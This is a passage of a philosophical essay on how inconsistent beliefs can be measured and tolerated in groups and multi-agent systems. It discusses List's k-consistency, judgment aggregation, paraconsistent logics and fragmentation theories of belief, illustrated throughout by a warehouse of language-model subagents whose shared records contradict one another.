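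The grade also changes as the agent reasons. If a subagent reads entries 1 and 3 and adds "order 12 ships today", its inference is valid, but the store now contains a claim that directly contradicts entry 4. In general, contradictions that involve more claims take more reasoning to reduce to a claim and its denial. This may be why large contradictions seem excusable, and it fits Cherniak's idea that we should blame agents mainly for missing what they could easily have inferred. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. It is easy to see that a hundred people can't each be taller than the next if the last is also taller than the first, while a contradiction among three equations can take a mathematician years to find.

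### Bigger majorities and subtler contradictions

List developed the measure to answer a proposal of Pettit's about learning from other people. Someone who takes over whatever most people believe runs into the discursive dilemma. Pettit suggested deferring only to large majorities, and pointed out that 70 per cent of a group can't accept each of "p", "q" and "not both p and q" unless somebody accepts all three. List replied that larger contradictions can still get through. His example has four agents, each of whom rejects one of four claims:

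| | p | q | r | not (p and q and r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Support | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Every agent is consistent, but the four claims can't all be true, so a group that adopts whatever 75 per cent of its members accept will contradict itself.

In general, if every member is k-consistent, the claims that more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept are k-consistent too. Suppose instead that the group accepted a minimally inconsistent set of k or fewer claims. For each claim, fewer than 1/k of the members fail to accept it. Since there are at most k claims, fewer than all the members fail to accept at least one of them. So at least one member accepts the whole set, which contradicts the assumption that every member is k-consistent.

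The threshold can't be any lower. For any minimally inconsistent set of k claims, the members can be divided into k equal groups, each of which leaves out a different claim and accepts the rest. Every member is then consistent, and exactly (k − 1)/k of them accept each claim. List's table is the case where k is 4.

A simple majority therefore rules out only contradictions of size 2 or less. Ruling out those of size 3 takes more than two thirds, and ruling out those of size 10 takes more than 90 per cent. Larger groups can rule out larger contradictions without requiring unanimity. In a firm of three, any rule short of unanimity allows some three-claim contradictions, but a team of a thousand agents that adopts whatever 999 of them accept cannot adopt a contradiction of fewer than a thousand claims.

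A group can also achieve full consistency by requiring more than (k − 1)/k support for each claim it adopts, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set that can be formed from the claims under discussion and their denials. As the claims become more numerous and more logically connected, k usually grows and the threshold approaches unanimity. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani, 2015) studies two rules that set thresholds locally, partly according to the opinions members submit, instead of using a single global threshold.

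The result holds even if the members are neither independent nor well informed. It therefore applies to a team of copies of one language model, which tend to make the same mistakes, but it guarantees only that their joint judgments are consistent, and those judgments can still all be wrong. List adds that even members who are reliable on simple questions may be unreliable on compound ones. Someone with a 70 per cent chance of judging p correctly and an independent 70 per cent chance of judging q correctly has only a 49 per cent chance of getting both right.

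### What the group leaves unsaid

A group that uses a supermajority rule gains consistency but gives up inferential closure, so it may not accept a claim that follows from others it accepts. Suppose four subagents vote on whether the pump is in stock, whether order 12 will ship if the pump is in stock, and whether order 12 will ship. Two accept all three claims. The third thinks that the pump is in stock but the order won't ship, so it rejects the conditional. The fourth thinks that the pump is missing and the order won't ship, but accepts the conditional. Under a rule that requires more than two thirds, the system accepts that the pump is in stock and that the order will ship if it is. It takes no view on whether the order will ship, because the vote is split two to two.

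List compares this to the lottery paradox, in which someone believes of each of a million tickets that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Only unanimity avoids the problem in general, and unanimous groups are rare. In List's table, a rule strict enough to guarantee full consistency would require all four agents to agree, and the group would adopt none of the four claims.

A group could also add the missing conclusions directly. If the adopted claims are fully consistent, everything that follows from them is consistent with them too, so the warehouse system could conclude that order 12 ships and still be consistent. But it would then be acting on a claim that only half its subagents accept. Adding conclusions is riskier for a group that is only k-consistent, because each one may reduce the number of claims needed to produce a contradiction.

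Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, faced the same problem when they asked how scientists should decide what a joint paper asserts. They think a team that asserts "p" and "if p then q" should be prepared to assert "q", because readers can fairly criticise a paper for what follows from it. They also think unanimity is too much to ask of a large collaboration, where few members can assess every part of the work. They recommend a majority vote on each claim, provided that the members' opinions after discussion produce a consistent result. If the result is inconsistent, the team may publish nothing, or the dissenters may take their names off the paper. Nearly a third of the roughly 600 scientists on one Fermilab experiment refused to sign a 2008 paper about apparent signs of new physics.

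This solution suits a paper better than a warehouse, because scientists can wait until they agree, while a warehouse has to decide today whether to ship order 12. Bright and colleagues also distinguish what a group publishes from what it believes, and they expect consistency only within each paper, not across everything a community publishes. A shared store that many subagents add to over several months is perhaps more like a collection of papers than a single paper.

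### The preface paradox

The preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965, casts doubt on the ideal of consistency assumed so far. An author writes a long history book and checks every sentence, so she has good reason to believe each one. But she knows that books this long always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of her sentences are surely false. Her beliefs can't all be true, but it is hard to say which she should give up.

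If the book contains a thousand independent statements and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that they all are is about one in 23,000. Its author would be foolish to deny that it contains a mistake, or to stop believing the individual statements, since each is very probably right. By List's measure her inconsistency is very mild, because producing the contradiction takes 1,001 beliefs, which are the thousand statements and the belief that at least one of them is false.

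Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, conclude that consistency is the wrong requirement and propose a weaker one. By their standard, an agent that answers yes or no to each question on a list is incoherent if some other set of answers would contain no more falsehoods than its own in any possible state of the world, and fewer in at least one. Such an agent could improve its answers without learning anything about the world.

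Every consistent agent passes this test, because its answers could all be true together, and any rival would then have at least one false answer. An inconsistent agent also passes if some assignment of probabilities makes each of its answers more likely than not. Changing any answer would then raise the expected number of false answers, so every rival must have more false answers in at least one possible case. The historian passes easily, since each statement in her book is 99 per cent likely to be true and her admission in the preface is even more likely.

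The same argument covers majority voting. If each member of a group is consistent, then for each member there is a possible situation in which all of that member's answers are true. We can choose one such situation per member and treat the choices as equally likely, counting a situation once for each member it was chosen for. A claim accepted by a majority is true in more than half of them, so its probability is above one half. The group's answers therefore pass, however badly they contradict one another. The three employees who voted on the guard were jointly coherent in this sense. Each of the three reasons for buying it gets a probability of two thirds, and the claim that not all three hold gets a probability of 1.

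That gets around the standard doctrinal paradox only as far as accuracy is concerned. The employees' company holds a set of judgments that no rival set is sure to match or beat in accuracy, but those judgments still support both buying the guard and not buying it. A historian can live with a mistake somewhere in her book because she rarely needs to rely on all of it at once, but the company's decision depends on all its judgments together.

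Briggs and colleagues also prove an impossibility result showing that more complex versions of the doctrinal paradox can arise even under the weaker requirement. The argument for majority voting assumed that each member is consistent, so it can fail if members are coherent only in the weaker sense.

Suppose that at most two of four warehouse bins can hold a pump, and that this limit is fixed for everyone. Four subagents inspect the bins. Each concludes that three bins hold a pump and one is empty, and each picks a different bin as the empty one. No subagent's answers can all be true. But each subagent passes the test, because if its three bins hold exactly two pumps and every pair is equally likely, each of the three has a two-thirds chance of holding one. For each bin, three of the four subagents say it holds a pump, so the majority view is that all four do. At least two of those answers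 must be false. The group therefore fails the test, because answering "no pump" for every bin would never produce more than two mistakes, and would produce fewer if only one bin held a pump or none did.

In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden reports a reply by Lara Buchak and Pettit to anyone who would dismiss the discursive dilemma because the preface paradox suggests that reasonable people contradict themselves anyway. They reply that the dilemma arises even for very simple claims, with no "and" or "or" inside them, and for inferences from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". A requirement to avoid these small contradictions is much weaker than the requirements that the preface and lottery paradoxes call into question.

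Probability theory supports this reply. At least one claim in a set of k contradictory claims must be false, so the probabilities that each is false add up to at least 1. The claims therefore can't all be more than (k − 1)/k likely, the same fraction that appears in List's result. This limit is about 99.9% for 1,001 claims but only 75% for four, so the historian's excuse is much weaker for a company with four judgments about a guard.

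Hedden himself proposes that a group should believe what its evidence supports, whatever its members believe. On his view only truths count as evidence, so a group's evidence can never include all of "p", "q" and "not both p and q". He admits that this approach also needs the controversial assumption that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to each claim. In the warehouse, the delivery note and the empty shelf would be the evidence, and entries 1 and 2 would be conclusions drawn from it. The evidence couldn't justify both.

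### Scoring the warehouse store

The store's six entries contain exactly two minimally inconsistent sets. Entries 1 and 2 form one, and entries 1, 3 and 4 form the other. No entry contradicts itself, so the store is 1-consistent, but it isn't 2-consistent because entries 1 and 2 contradict each other. Deleting entry 2 would make the store 2-consistent but leave the contradiction among entries 1, 3 and 4. Deleting entry 1 instead would remove both contradictions, though this doesn't show that entry 1 is the false one.

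Without entry 2, the store also passes the probability version of the weaker test. Three possibilities could each have a probability of one third: the pump is in stock and the order ships, the pump is in stock and the order doesn't ship, or the pump is missing and the order doesn't ship. Entries 1, 3 and 4 are each true in two of the three, so each has a probability of two thirds, although they can't all be true together. Entries 1 and 2 can't both have probabilities above one half, because their probabilities always add up to 1.

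Computer scientists have proposed many other ways of scoring a contradictory database. In 2008, Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny studied measures built from minimally inconsistent sets. The simplest measure counts these sets. They also divided the blame for each contradiction equally among the claims in it. In the warehouse store, entry 1 scores 1/2 for one contradiction and 1/3 for the other, for a total of 5/6. Entry 2 scores 1/2, entries 3 and 4 score 1/3 each, and the two unrelated entries score 0.

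Another common measure is the share of entries that belong to at least one minimally inconsistent set. In 2002, Kevin Knight instead used the highest probability that every claim in a set could reach at once. The measures give the following results for the warehouse store and three variations on it. The last variation has 99 entries in 33 separate trios, each with the same form as entries 1, 3 and 4 but about a different pump and order.

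| Store | Smallest contradiction | Number of minimally inconsistent sets | Entries involved | Highest probability all entries can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six entries | 2 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 1/2 |
| Without entry 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 2/3 |
| With 94 unrelated entries added | 2 | 2 | 4 of 100 | 1/2 |
| 33 separate trios | 3 | 33 | 99 of 99 | 2/3 |

The measures disagree about the last two stores. List's and Knight's both favour the store of 33 trios, where every entry is part of a contradiction, over the store with 96 entries that conflict with nothing. Counting the contradictory sets, or the entries in them, reverses the order. The second ranking seems closer to what a warehouse manager would say, since any entry a subagent looked up in the store of trios would be in dispute.

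Counting also has faults. If ten subagents each recorded that the pump was in stock, in slightly different words, the six-entry store would grow to fifteen entries and its two minimally inconsistent sets would become twenty, though the dispute would still be about one pump. Adding unrelated entries, like the 94 in the earlier example, lowers the share of entries involved without helping the subagents who handle order 12.

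### Why one contradiction can be enough to prove anything

Classical logic doesn't help grade contradictory stores, because it treats them all alike. Entry 1, that the pump is in stock, implies that the pump is in stock or the loading bay is on fire, since an "or" claim is true if either half is. Entry 2, that the pump is not in stock, rules out the first half, so the loading bay is on fire. The same two steps would prove any other claim, including that the loading bay is not on fire.

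Larger contradictions have the same effect but take more steps. Entries 1 and 3 imply "order 12 ships today", which can then be used against entry 4 in the same way. A store whose smallest contradiction takes 1,589 claims therefore has the same classical consequences as one that contains only a claim and its denial. This rarely harms people, since few would think of adding a fire to a sentence about a pump. But a program that answers questions by searching for a proof could, when asked about the loading bay, prove both that it opens at six and that it doesn't.

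A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not entail everything. Stanisław Jaśkowski devised an early one in 1948 by thinking about discussions. Each participant's assertions count as asserted, but nobody may combine assertions from different participants as though one person had made them all. Entry 1 still entails "the pump is in stock or the loading bay is on fire", but the subagent that wrote entry 2 never accepted this, so it doesn't follow that the loading bay is on fire.

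Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, from 1979, blocks the derivation differently, by allowing a claim to be both true and false. If "the pump is in stock" is both, then the "or" claim is true because its first half is true, and entry 2 is also true, but the claim about the fire can be only false. Nuel Belnap proposed a similar logic in 1977 for computers that receive information from several sources. Its four values record whether the computer has been told that a claim is true, that it is false, both or neither. The claim about the pump would be marked "both", and the claim about the loading bay's opening hour would be marked "true".

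These logics limit the damage from a contradiction by giving up inferences that are usually useful. Suppose one subagent writes that the pump is in stock and another writes that order 12 ships if the pump is in stock. Under Jaśkowski's rule, no subagent may combine the two to conclude that order 12 ships, though subagents often share a store so that they can combine their information. Priest's logic blocks the same inference when "if p then q" means only "not p or q".

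A more selective method, which Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970, considers every consistent selection of entries that would become inconsistent if any other entry were added, and keeps whatever follows from each of them. The warehouse store has three such selections. One drops entry 1, another drops entries 2 and 3, and the last drops entries 2 and 4. Only entries 5 and 6 appear in all three. A system using this method could still use the loading bay's opening hour and the forklift's inspection date, but would not conclude whether the pump was in stock.

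Changing the logic can also change whether a group contradicts itself. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) defines consistency for a group's judgments without fixing the background logic. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) identifies a weaker logic in which majority voting by consistent members never produces a contradiction. In this logic, accepting "p" and accepting "q" separately doesn't commit anyone to "p and q", so the three majority judgments in the dilemma no longer contradict one another. Other voting rules can still produce contradictions in this logic, including some that accept a claim whenever it reaches a fixed quota of votes.

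Paraconsistent logic doesn't limit how much inconsistency an agent can carry. It guarantees at most that a set of statements containing contradictions need not entail every statement. If meeting that condition were enough to have beliefs, a system could accept almost every statement along with its negation and still qualify.

### Could a score mark the threshold for agency?

List didn't offer k-consistency as a condition for being an agent, and it would make a poor one. If an agent had to be 2-consistent, a company with a million sound records and one pair that contradict each other would have no beliefs at all, while the store of 33 trios would qualify. Cherniak had already argued that a ban on direct contradictions alone would leave us unable to predict what a believer will do. Requiring 3-consistency would exclude the trios, but it would also exclude a company with a million sound records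 and a single three-claim contradiction.

It is also too easy to score well by believing very little. If a committee adopts only what its members unanimously accept, and they never agree, it is perfectly consistent but has no views to act on. List argues in *Collective Wisdom* that we would hardly call an expert panel or a court wise if its judgments weren't at least minimally coherent. It would also have to deliver some judgments for us to call it wise, and a system with no beliefs is a poor candidate for agency.

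The more serious problem is that these scores depend only on logical form. If entries 1 and 2 were "the loading bay door is green" and "the loading bay door is not green", they would still form a contradiction of size 2, but it would affect nothing the system does if nobody paints or orders doors. If they were "these stock figures are current" and "these stock figures are not current", the size would still be 2, but every subagent that checks the stock would have a reason both to trust what it finds and to ignore it.

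Designers could attach weights to contradictions, and Hunter explored ways of rating their significance as early as 2003. For an account of agency, the natural weight would be the number of decisions that a contradiction affects. If the warehouse system makes 200 decisions a day and a contradiction about the pump affects three of them, its beliefs may still explain the other 197. Someone would have to decide what counts as a decision and how much each one matters, since losing an important customer may outweigh a hundred correct forklift bookings. The weights would also depend on what the system is trying to achieve, so whoever set them would already be treating it as having goals.

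The number of affected decisions can't be determined from the store's entries alone, either. Two warehouses could have the same six entries. In one, the dispatch subagent relies on entry 1 while the customer subagent relies on entry 4, so every pump order ends in an apology for a delay that never happens. In the other, a single subagent handles everything involving pumps and always checks the shelf before acting. Every measure gives the two stores the same score, although only the first warehouse sends these mistaken apologies.

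## Contradictory beliefs stored or used separately

Fragmentation theories of belief focus on which beliefs guide which decisions, something the inconsistency scores leave out. They divide an inconsistent believer's beliefs into fragments, each internally consistent and each guiding behaviour only in some situations. Because the contradictory beliefs are in different fragments, the believer never has to act on both at once.

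### Two maps of Princeton

The standard example is a mistake David Lewis described in 1982. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how such a person might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. In both places he says the street and the railway are parallel.

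Egan thinks that attributing a single, inconsistent map to Lewis would explain very little. It is hard to say how anyone would act on the belief that a town is geometrically impossible, and Lewis doesn't pick directions at random or study exotic geometries. He acts on one consistent map in the street and a different one on the train. Egan therefore compares belief to an atlas, an image he takes from Seth Yalcin. On one page the street and the railway both run east–west, and on another they both run north–south. They are parallel on both pages, so Lewis relies on that belief in both places. Lewis writes that the body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

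Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in 1984 by thinking about inference. He represented a state of belief as the set of possible worlds it leaves open. A person in that state believes whatever is true in all those worlds, which includes every consequence of their beliefs. Since nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, Stalnaker proposed that a person has several such states, or fragments. If the premises of a conclusion lie in different fragments, the person may not believe the conclusion until they put the premises together. Each fragment is therefore perfectly logical, and the only imperfection is in how the fragments are connected. A contradiction about a pump can't prove that the loading bay is on fire, because no fragment contains both of the contradictory claims.

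Several fragments can be active at once. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's about a chess player who plays expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their own games. To describe him, we have to say which kinds of behaviour each fragment guides and when. Organisations nearly always have several fragments active at once, because their departments act at the same time.

### Information that is available for some purposes

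Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the idea more precise. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized phone books sorted by number, which let them quickly find the name behind a number. An ordinary phone book contained the same listings, but a hacker would have had to search hundreds of pages to find the name. Memory can work similarly. Jack can't say who lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. He can answer only one of the two questions, but we would predict that he can answer both if we said he believes Beatrice lives there, and neither if we said he doesn't.

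Elga and Rayo use an access table to describe a person who uses contradictory beliefs in different situations. Each row pairs a kind of situation with the information available to the person in it, and the person acts on that information and their desires. In one example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. We can predict what each witness will do from their access table, but not from the description "believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't", which fits both equally well.

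Here is part of a table for the warehouse, supposing that one subagent buys new stock:

| Situation | Information the subagent uses |
|---|---|
| Dispatching orders | The pump is in stock, and if it is in stock, order 12 ships today. |
| Buying new stock | The pump is not in stock. |
| Answering customers | Order 12 will not ship today. |
| Booking the forklift | The date of the next inspection. |

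Every row is consistent. If one subagent handled everything to do with pumps, a single row would replace the top three, so two systems with the same entries can have different tables.

Elga and Rayo would attribute a belief to the system in the table only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect from someone who has that belief. If dispatch treats the pump as in stock and every other subagent treats it as missing, the system as a whole hardly believes that it is in stock. Elga and Rayo reject, though they find it tempting, the simpler rule that a believer believes whatever appears in any row. Under that rule, the system would believe both that the pump is in stock and that it isn't.

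Elga and Rayo's later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), turns the table into a theory of rational decisions. Each row contains a set of probabilities, and the agent should choose the action with the highest expected value under the row for its current situation. Elga and Rayo also assume some coherence between rows, so that "obvious" logical information becomes available as the agent's attention shifts.

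### Hoek's puzzles

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek thinks fragmentation allows too much. He shares Cherniak's aim of finding a standard between perfect logic and none. Under such a standard, believers should accept the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoid blatant contradictions, but need not see remote consequences or avoid hidden contradictions. He argues that two common assumptions about belief make it impossible to state such a standard.

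His puzzle about closure starts from the fact that anyone who believes that tigers and zebras have stripes believes that tigers have stripes. But someone can believe that a box contains thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs without believing that it contains 156 eggs, because they haven't multiplied. Stalnaker's picture implies that logically equivalent claims are the same belief. On that assumption, if p entails q, anyone who believes p also believes "p and q", because the two are equivalent. If believing a conjunction also means believing each half, as it does with tigers and zebras, then they believe q. It follows that people believe everything that any of their beliefs entails, including the number of eggs.

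A person can have inconsistent beliefs without believing any single self-contradictory claim. Joe knows that Sarah's birthday party is on Wednesday evening and that he has to go. Without making the connection, he looks in his diary and comes to believe that he is free that evening. These beliefs are inconsistent, but Joe surely doesn't believe that he is free that evening and also has to go to a party then. If we assume that people believe the conjunction of all their beliefs, he does believe this, and a standard that forbids self-contradictory beliefs forbids every inconsistency.

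Fragmentation theories avoid the second puzzle because they don't combine beliefs from different fragments. Hoek objects that a believer can then accept a claim in one fragment and its denial in another. Cherniak wanted us to be able to infer something about what a person doesn't believe from what they do believe, but "switch fragments, and all bets are off". A fragmentation theorist could require any two fragments to be consistent. Hoek replies that this seems arbitrary, since we could just as well require it of any four or any five. It is also unclear how fragments that are really separate would stay consistent with one another.

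### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek proposes that every belief answers a particular question. A question divides up the possibilities. "What month is it?" divides them into twelve, and "What date is it?" divides them further. The question about the month is part of the question about the date, because any complete answer to the second also answers the first.

He then states two conditions. The first is that someone with a view on a question must believe exactly those answers to each of its parts that their view on the whole question entails. So a person who thinks it is 13 March must think it is March, and a person who can't decide between 13 March and 13 April must be unsure of the month. The second is that nobody may believe an outright absurdity, meaning a claim that rules out every possibility without distinguishing between any of them.

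These conditions solve the puzzle about closure by requiring believers to accept only those consequences of their beliefs that concern part of a question they have already considered. Hoek borrows Stalnaker's example of King William, who believed that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William didn't believe this, because nobody in his time could ask about nuclear war.

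The conditions also distinguish blatant contradictions from hidden ones. Suppose someone believes that Jill and Jack are over twenty-one and that Jane and Jill are under eighteen. These beliefs answer different questions, but both questions include Jill's age, and they give incompatible answers about it, so the contradiction is blatant. Joe's three beliefs answer questions with no part in common, so his contradiction is hidden and he can still be minimally rational. On this view, chains of overlapping questions connect beliefs about quite different subjects in what Hoek calls a web, so beliefs are not kept in sealed compartments.

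Hoek's conditions draw the line between permitted and forbidden contradictions in a different place from List's measure. Someone might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Hoek counts this contradiction as hidden, because any two of the beliefs overlap only on one man's height, and they don't disagree about that. Someone else might be certain that Montesquieu was a novelist, an architect or a banjo player, but also certain that he wasn't a novelist, wasn't an architect and wasn't a banjo player. Hoek counts this contradiction as blatant, because all four beliefs concern the same question. A rule of 3-consistency would forbid the beliefs about Hob and allow the ones about Montesquieu, while Hoek's conditions do the opposite. Hoek seems right about Montesquieu, but many people would notice the contradiction about Hob straight away.

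Questions also help to explain why reasoning is hard. Fragmentation theorists have suggested that deduction consists of putting separate beliefs together. Hoek points out that a standard version of arithmetic has nine axioms, which take eight steps to join, whether one wants to prove Fermat's Last Theorem or just that the order in which two numbers are multiplied doesn't matter. So the number of beliefs to be joined can't explain why one proof is harder than the other. He thinks reasoners often make progress by asking a new question. Suppose Jack is looking at Kate, Kate is looking at George, Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? In a survey by the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86 per cent of people said there wasn't enough information to tell. The answer is yes, which becomes clear once they ask whether Kate is married.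 If she is, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one, and if she isn't, Kate is.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also finds fragmentation promising but "a crude simplification". A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate may know everything needed to see it but fail to access that knowledge. For a collective, this means that bringing two records together may achieve nothing unless somebody also asks the question that connects them.

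### How sharp is the line?

Hoek says that his account draws a sharp line between minimal rationality and irrationality, while other theories leave it vague or arbitrary. The line is sharp if we know which questions a believer has considered and how they answered them, but the entries in the warehouse store aren't labelled with questions.

Entries 1 and 2 give conflicting answers to "Is the pump in stock?", so no minimally rational believer accepts both. Whether the contradiction among entries 1, 3 and 4 is hidden or blatant depends on which questions the system has considered. Suppose entry 3 answers only a yes-or-no question about whether order 12 ships if the pump is in stock. Then the three entries answer questions that don't overlap, and their contradiction is hidden. Suppose instead the system has considered the pump and the order together, as one question with four possible answers,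 because the pump may be in stock or not and in either case the order may ship or not. Entry 1 rules out the two answers where the pump is out of stock, entry 4 rules out the two where the order ships, and entry 3 rules out the one where the pump is in stock but the order doesn't ship. No answer is left, so the contradiction is blatant.

The same three sentences can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on what the subagents do with them, and the evidence about that may be as vague as Cherniak's "some, but not necessarily all". Hoek also expects ordinary adults to meet his conditions "for the most part". If someone can sometimes fail them and still have beliefs, we again have to ask how often.

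### When one decision needs both records

Suppose a city council's highways department lists Mill Lane as a public road and mends its potholes, while the parking department lists it as private and issues no fines there. This can go on for years. Then the council considers parking meters for the lane, which the highways department would install and the parking department would enforce.

A fragmentation theorist can describe the earlier years with two rows of a table, one for repairs and one for fines. The decision about the meters is a new situation, and we can't predict the outcome from either row. If the official in charge opens only the highways file, we should expect the council to go ahead, and if they open only the parking file, to drop the plan. If they open both, no consistent fragment can contain what they read, and they will have to give up one record or leave the matter open. Egan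 calls this process defragmentation. He thinks that removing the belief with less evidence is a fairly good way to do it and that inferring everything from the contradiction is a very bad one, but he knows of no general theory.

On Hoek's account, if both records express the council's beliefs, the council was already less than minimally rational before anyone thought of meters, because it had two answers to one question. If the contradiction were hidden, the council could be minimally rational until the decision made someone ask a question that covered all the conflicting records. No answer would then fit every record, so the council would have to change at least one before answering. Hoek doesn't offer a theory of how to choose which belief to change.

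The two views also differ on what to expect when new evidence arrives. Suppose the council establishes that the lane is public. A minimally rational believer in Hoek's sense has to give the same answer wherever the question comes up, so the parking department should change its record too. According to Egan, new evidence often reaches only some fragments, so parking may go on treating the lane as private. Egan's view seems to describe organisations better, since people who give one office a new address may still get letters from another at the old one. Hoek's view seems more useful as a standard that we can reasonably ask organisations to meet.

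Suppose a warehouse customer wants a refund if order 12 won't ship today. A subagent with only entry 4 in its context will pay the refund. If dispatch has only entries 1 and 3, it will pack the pump, and the customer will get both the pump and the money. An access table with separate rows for refunds and dispatch would predict this outcome. If one subagent has entries 1, 3 and 4 in its context and has to decide whether to pay, the decision raises the combined question about the pump and the order. To answer coherently, the subagent would then have to reject an entry, or at least stop relying on it.

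### One divided agent or several?

If the dispatch and customer subagents each have consistent beliefs, we could say that there are two agents and no contradiction. Egan raises the same problem about people. He can imagine a body with one agent in charge by day and another by night, but he doesn't know where the boundary lies between such cases and ordinary fragmentation. Cherniak suggested checking how many contradictions disappear when we separate the beliefs. That test is useful, but it depends only on what the beliefs are, not on whether anything connects them.

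The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks a commitment to rational unity holds an agent's beliefs and aims together. This means resolving conflicts among them, accepting what follows from them, and working out what would be best to do in light of them all. An agent exists wherever there is such a commitment, and the beliefs and aims it covers make up the agent's point of view. An agent's boundaries depend on which projects call for this unity, so one person can contain several agents, and several people can together form one.

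Rovane's example is a philosophy department that has to design a coherent PhD curriculum. Its members could argue and then vote, but if students asked why a course was required, the members could only cite the vote. Instead, they can pool every consideration that any of them thinks relevant and work out what these considerations support together. They then reason from the department's point of view, and the department can give students reasons for the requirement beyond the vote. Rovane concludes that the thoughts in one member's head may belong to two agents: the department and an agent "somewhat smaller than human size" that pursues the member's other projects.

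On Rovane's view, agents can fail to achieve unity and still be committed to it, as long as they think they ought to achieve it and criticise themselves when they don't. The council can therefore be one agent despite its contradictory records. If the officials in both departments would regard the mismatch over Mill Lane as the council's mistake, which the council ought to correct, there is one agent with inconsistent beliefs. If each department would consider the other's list none of its business, there are two agents, at least as far as the lane is concerned.

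A rival answer is based on what the parts have to do together. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard imagines that the two halves of a person's brain disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to the limbs. The halves of the body would try to do different things, and neither half of the brain would get its way. They have to settle on something because they share one body. Korsgaard also argues that when people deliberate, they see themselves as standing above their conflicting desires and choosing among them, so her case doesn't rest on the body alone. But she thinks sharing a body makes unity a practical necessity, and that people who share a territory need to form a state for much the same reason. They become one agent when they adopt a way of resolving conflicts and give certain decisions authority over everyone.

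Rovane denies that sharing a body is enough. Animals coordinate their limbs without reasoning about what would be best overall, and so do people whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected. These people are a hard case for any theory because they behave much as they did before in everyday life, but in certain experiments each half responds to things the other hasn't seen. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* treats the halves as two thinkers, but notes that the one that talks says "I" about what either has done. It may ask "Why did I do that?", but it never blames the other half. If it did, we would be more inclined to see two people. What a speaker says about itself is much weaker evidence for language-model subagents, which will write "we" to customers if instructed to.

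Shared control doesn't seem to be enough to make a group a single agent either. Two rival rail companies that share a single track have to agree on who goes when, or neither can run its trains, but they remain rivals. Korsgaard could reply that they form a single agent for scheduling trains, since she allows that two people can become one agent for a particular activity. But that agent would have views about little except train times, so it wouldn't contradict itself if the companies disagreed about ticket prices.

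Commitment has the opposite weakness, since a board might sincerely regard every inconsistency in its company as its own fault and still have no influence over what the staff do. Commitment is also hard to test for in software, because Rovane insists that it is more than a disposition to behave in a certain way. A designer can instruct subagents to keep the store consistent, but the commitment may then be the designer's.

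Unlike the rail companies and the powerless board, Rovane's department and Korsgaard's state each have a way of making decisions for the whole group that their parts treat as binding. This seems to be the best sign that a divided collective is one agent. If dispatch and customer service would both follow a ruling on whether order 12 ships, they are parts of one agent that currently has inconsistent beliefs about the order. If neither would change its behaviour whatever anyone else decided, they are two agents that share a database. The answer can vary by subject, so the same subagents might form one agent for orders and several for stock counts.

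### Can fragments excuse any contradiction?

Suppose a warehouse program tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to treat the pump as in stock. A fragmentation theorist could give it one fragment for 9:01, in which the pump is in stock, and another for 9:02, in which it isn't. Each fragment would be consistent, and together they would fit everything the program did. As Egan recognizes, if we may add fragments without limit, we can "explain" any behaviour, but the explanation only redescribes what happened.

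Elga and Rayo answer that the situations in a table should be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically. A table for the coin-tossing program doesn't meet this standard, because it needs a new row every minute and can't be used to predict the next one. Two rows are enough for the witness, since they cover any number of line-ups and sketches.

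Egan also mentions the possibility of requiring fragments to correspond to something in how the believer actually stores and uses information. This is hard to check in people, but software designers can often check it by recording what each subagent had in its context when it acted. If dispatch ships the pump when it has read entry 1 and holds it back when it has read entry 2, the fragments correspond to a real difference in what it read. If it had both entries in its context each time, separate records don't explain why it acted differently. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a related distinction between divided beliefs and another explanation of why thinkers can't access information they have. A subagent can have two entries in its context and still fail to work out what they imply.

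Even when there is good evidence that an agent's beliefs are fragmented, the fragmentation explains a mistake without excusing it. Egan thinks fragmentation can be sensible, for example when it keeps beliefs from an unreliable source from affecting too many decisions. A driver in Baltimore also saves effort by ignoring what they know about the streets of New Brunswick. But a driver in Baltimore who could recall only the streets of New Brunswick would be doing very badly, and so is a warehouse that checks the stock count when it books the forklift but ignores it when it ships a pump.

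These constraints rule out the coin-tosser, but they don't set a maximum number of fragments. If a table with four rows predicts nearly all of the 200 decisions a warehouse makes in a day, that is a good reason to attribute beliefs to the warehouse. A table that needs 200 rows only records the decisions. Attributing beliefs stops being worthwhile somewhere between four and 200 rows, depending on how much we expect it to predict.

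## Agency as predictability, and its critics

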